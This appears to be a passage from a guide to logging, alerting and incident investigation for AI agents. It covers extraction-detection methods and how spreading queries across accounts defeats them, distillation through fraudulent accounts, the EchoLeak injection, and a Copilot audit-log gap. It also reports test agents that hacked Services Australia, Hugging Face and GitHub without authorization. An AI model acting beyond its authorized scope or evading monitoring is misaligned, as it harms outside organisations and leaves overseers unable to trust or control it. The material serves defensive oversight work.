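The second alert detects many small refunds spread across agents. Suppose one card receives six refunds of €45 in a week, through four customer accounts and five of the shop's 20 copies of the agent. None of the refunds needs approval, and no account reaches its weekly limit.

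```
alert if, for one tenant and payout card, within 7 days:
  completed refunds of €50 or less add up to more than €200
```

This rule needs the tenant, a keyed hash of the payout card, the executed amount, the effect and the time. It should add up refunds from all the copies, since each copy's log contains only one or two of them. The log should also record which copy issued each refund. If all six came from one copy, that copy may be faulty, but refunds spread over five copies suggest that the cause is the customer or an input that all the copies read.

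The sample record for order 7731 doesn't include the payout card or which copy of the agent handled it, so this alert would not work on it, even though the record was detailed enough to explain one refund. A shop should therefore write its alerts, like its audit rules, before it chooses which fields to log.

### Queries that copy a model

A series of requests can be harmful without involving any refunds. In model extraction, an attacker could send a fraud model thousands of invented requests, record its decisions and train a copy on the pairs. The attacker could then practise defeating the copy without the shop noticing. No single request does any harm, so a detector has to examine the series.

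An early method is *PRADA*, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues released in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019. They designed it for image classifiers. The extraction attacks of that time began with a few real images and then made many slightly altered versions of them, to find out where the classifier's decision changed. PRADA looks for the unnatural spacing this produces:

1. When a caller sends a query *x*, the software notes the class *c* that the model assigned to it.
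2. It measures the distance from *x* to the nearest earlier query in *G*<sub>c</sub>, a stored set of that caller's queries in the same class:

$$d(x) = \min_{y \in G_c} \lVert x - y \rVert$$

3. It adds *x* to the stored set only if this distance is large enough, which saves memory.
4. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme ones and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
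5. It raises an alert if they fit the curve too badly.

The fourth step uses the Shapiro–Wilk test. With the *n* distances sorted from smallest to largest, its statistic is:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

The constants *a*<sub>i</sub> come from the expected values of a sorted normal sample, and *W* is close to 1 when the distances resemble such a sample. An honest caller's photographs differ from one another by varying amounts, and these distances roughly followed a bell curve in the researchers' data. Altered copies of the same image are separated by small, nearly equal distances, which add a spike beside the curve and lower *W*. The operator chooses the alert threshold for *W* for each model.

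Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected every earlier extraction attack they tried, with no false alarms. This was a strong result for its time, but it depended on how those attackers made their queries. An attacker who sends thousands of real photographs produces distances between queries that look like those of ordinary use. The method would also work badly for a refund agent, because honest customers often send nearly identical messages, such as "where is my parcel?", and the distances between them would be close to zero.

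Spreading queries across accounts weakens any test that examines one caller at a time. If an attacker sends 10,000 queries from 200 accounts, each account sends only 50, too few for PRADA's test to begin. Even if each account sends more, the attacker can send an image from one account and each altered version from a different one, so the small distances that would reveal the attack never occur within a single account. The operator has to link the accounts first and then test each group, because 10,000 suspicious queries would be lost among millions of honest ones if everyone's queries were tested together.

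### What developers have disclosed about distillation

For language models, the main concern is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distill their own models, but disputes arise when a competitor does it in violation of the provider's terms. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence of distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it published no usage data with the claim.

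In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese AI developers, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic programmer could reach without help. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with other customers' ordinary traffic.

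The useful evidence was therefore mostly in the links between accounts. Anthropic described accounts with matching patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and it used internet addresses and request metadata to decide who was behind them. The same kinds of field reveal that 12 refund accounts have one owner. Google reported a smaller campaign in February 2026 that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning.

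These disclosures show that large campaigns leave traces in usage data, but not how many campaigns went unnoticed. Outsiders can't check the attributions because the companies kept the underlying logs private. The companies were also accusing competitors. A legitimate customer running a large benchmark could produce much the same traffic, and none of the three companies said how often its detectors flag such customers by mistake.

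### Reconstructing an incident

An alert only selects records for a person to examine. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to the next stage, finding out why an agent did something harmful. They look for a chain of causes of three types:

- System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training, its system prompt and its scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's input and handles its output.
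- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a document containing an injection.
- Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice an input, understand it, choose an action or carry the action out. The term implies nothing about whether the model thinks as a person does.

The €400 proposal on order 7731 is a good test case for this because nobody has yet explained the extra zero. It did no harm, so under the OECD definitions that Ezell and colleagues use, it would at most be a hazard, an event that could plausibly have led to an incident. The same analysis applies to hazards and incidents.

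The investigator first suspends routine deletion of the records involved. She then reconstructs the inputs, the outputs and the system state. The inputs are the system prompt, message 55, order 7731 and order note 9, as the model received them. The outputs are the two tool calls and any reasoning text the model produced. The system state is everything else that could have affected the result, including the versions of the model, the prompt and the refund tool, the model's settings, and what the tools and the order database contained at the time.

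Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of the model and of each other component, including filters and parsing code. They also recommend recording a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping agent's basket. The operator may not have access to some of this information. For example, if an agent works in the user's own browser, only the user may know which permissions or settings were active.

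### Testing possible causes

With the records in front of her, the investigator can list the explanations and the evidence that would test each one:

| Possible cause | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asked for €400 | contextual | message 55 |
| Somebody wrote €400 in the order note | contextual | order note 9, as stored in the database |
| Code altered the note before the model read it | system | the stored note, compared with the model's input |
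| A recent prompt change caused the error | system | the change log, and reruns with the old prompt |
| The model misread a correct figure | cognitive | the input, any reasoning text, and reruns |

Suppose message 55 asks for an ordinary refund and mentions no amount. The note in the database reads "refund 40.0 agreed", but the model's input reads "refund 400 agreed" because a function that removes punctuation from notes deleted the decimal point. If the log recorded only the note's ID, an investigator would find the correct version in the database and probably blame the model.

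The altered note is now the most likely cause, but the order also said that the customer had paid €40, so the model had the right figure too. She can test whether the note made the difference by running the same version of the model again with its tools disconnected from real payments. Suppose it proposes €400 in 34 of 100 runs with the original input, and in none of 100 runs with the decimal point restored. With the previous system prompt and the altered note, it proposes €400 in 31 of 100. The altered note clearly makes the error more likely, and the recent change to the system prompt probably has little effect.

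She needs many runs because the model proposed the right amount about two times in three even with the bad note, so a single rerun would probably have shown no error. Even 100 runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The test also requires access to the same model. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set up secure access programmes so that outside investigators can rerun a serious incident on the version involved.

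The investigation found that the punctuation code, a system factor, created the wrong figure. The model then made a cognitive error by following the note instead of the order. The shop can fix the code directly. It can also tell the model that the order takes precedence, but validation should still stop the refund if the model gets this wrong again. The model's reasoning text could help explain the cognitive error, although Ezell and colleagues warn that such text doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

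The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to weigh causes in a similar way after some of its test agents acted against real people and organisations in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a misconfigured prompt in some runs gave the agent the false impression that nothing within the intended scope would solve the task. AISI concluded that the faulty prompt was only part of the cause, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

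### When the evidence was never recorded

Outsiders often can't determine why an AI system took a harmful action. Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office documents and email. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot disclose private information, and Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it. The public advisories describe what happened but leave out the prompts, the outputs and the design of the filters. The advisories therefore don't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's request or distinguished the two and complied anyway. The first problem would call for better separation of sources, and the second for better training.

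In July 2025 Zack Korman, a security researcher, found a different Copilot fault, which left file access out of the customer's own audit log. If a user asked for a summary of a company file without a link to it, Copilot could provide one without the log showing that anyone had accessed the file. Korman's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the fault in August and told him it did not plan to notify customers.

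An employee about to leave for a competitor could have read confidential files this way, perhaps without knowing that the log had missed it. An investigator who later searched for everyone who had opened those files would have found an ordinary-looking log with no entry for that employee. Hashes and signatures would not have revealed the omission, because nobody had altered the log. The omission is also worse than an obvious gap, such as a blank day, because the investigator would at least know to look elsewhere if a day were blank.

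Companies that relied on the log before the fix can't recover the missing entries from it, and without a notice they wouldn't know to distrust it. In a safer design, the component that fetches a file also writes the log entry, regardless of what the assistant includes in its reply. Shop A can test its own log for the same fault by having the agent read an order in every way it can, with and without mentioning the order to the customer, and checking that the log has an entry for each read.

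### Three incidents in 2026

In three incidents in the summer of 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and AISI acted without authorization on other organisations' systems. Detection (noticing the activity), attribution (connecting it to particular agents) and notice (telling the affected organisation) went differently in each incident.

| | Services Australia | Hugging Face | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
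| Unauthorized activity | 19 June | 11–13 July | 25–28 July |
| First detection | OpenAI's review of old runs, by 12 August | Hugging Face, by 16 July | AISI's monitoring, 28 July |
| Attribution | the same review | 20 July | 28 July |
| Notice | 10 September | 20 July, when OpenAI made contact about the credentials | before AISI published its report |

An OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on the statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts the access at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia. Infosecurity Magazine dates the notice to 10 September, 83 days later. It dates the access to 18 June, the American date, which would make the delay 84 days.

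For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the activity. It found it only after the Hugging Face incident led it to review what Information Age describes as billions of old runs. For the other 29 days, its security team had the incident on record, but the Australian government did not. Better detection could have shortened the first period, but shortening the second would have required a better procedure for telling people.

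OpenAI emailed its notice at 2.42 in the morning to an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. The agency's staff opened it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays a later OpenAI statement that lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An early notice may be wrong in details like this, so the sender should correct it as the investigation goes on, and the recipient shouldn't rely on its reassurances.

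Services Australia didn't detect the access either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. The company says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and called staff to review it urgently, but nobody outside OpenAI appears to have tested this claim.

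OpenAI has since been quicker at least once, alerting the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said at the same parliamentary hearing that the company would in future notify affected parties immediately, even before it fully understood what had happened.

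The main problem in the Hugging Face case was attribution. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems. This activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but investigating it led OpenAI to that attack.

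On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files their agents had stored on an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face again to have them revoked. Willison's favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) is that the credentials had already been revoked. Hugging Face had replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside account, so the two companies were very probably investigating the same incident.

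The match depended on both sides having identifiers they could compare. Shop A and its payment service could prepare for this by logging a hash of each access token. They could then compare hashes to check whether they had seen the same token, without revealing it. A plain hash would be enough because a random token, unlike a phone number, is far too long to guess.

After the attack had been attributed to a company, an outside investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face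 breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, so the outside investigation can't establish when OpenAI should first have noticed.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of attack code, The Record reports. Hugging Face instead used open-source models on its own machines, according to OpenAI's first public notice of the incident (2026). An organisation that plans to investigate with an AI model should first test it on a log of a simulated attack.

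AISI had the fastest response. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI could easily tell who was responsible because it was running the agents and had their transcripts. Over the following days, staff used automated scanning and manual reading to find 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

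AISI's hour is counted from the alert, so it can't be compared with Services Australia's 83 days, which are counted from the access. AISI took about three days from the first unsanctioned action on 25 July, which is also when the time in the loss formula starts. AISI acknowledges that general security monitoring caught the behaviour after the fact and that monitoring designed for the evaluation, which it is now adding, could have flagged or blocked it sooner. It notified GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and worked with it to tell the users involved, but its public summary doesn't give dates for these notices.

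The Australian case points to a problem with how long shop A stores chats. When a chat has no proposed action, the shop keeps its full text for 30 days. If it found out after 54 days that its agent had been disclosing addresses in ordinary replies, it would already have deleted the text of the earliest chats. It could keep the texts longer, which would reduce its customers' privacy, or it could search them for harmful disclosures every week, before they are deleted. Weekly searches are better because they would also end the harm sooner.

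The shop should also decide in advance whom to tell. If the company that runs the agent finds refunds on the wrong shop's orders, it needs a named person at that shop and a phone number that somebody answers. A general inbox was not enough even for a government agency with a round-the-clock security team.

### Checking whether the records are good enough

Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the consulting firm Deloitte in which 74% of surveyed companies expected to use AI agents at least moderately within two years, but only 21% said they had a mature governance model for autonomous agents. These figures are self-reported, and a governance model can seem mature even when the logs it relies on have gaps. Companies that relied on Copilot's audit log before August 2025, for example, had no obvious reason to doubt it.

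Wang and colleagues conclude from their review that detailed logs don't necessarily contain enough evidence to support the claims people want to base on them.

Infosecurity Magazine proposes a more informative check than a survey. An organisation picks one agent and one consequential action that agent took last week. Its staff try to establish, using only existing records, who the agent was, what it was allowed to do, why the software permitted the action, what the agent had read beforehand and how events unfolded. Shop A could pick a refund at random every month and ask an employee who was not involved in it to do this check.
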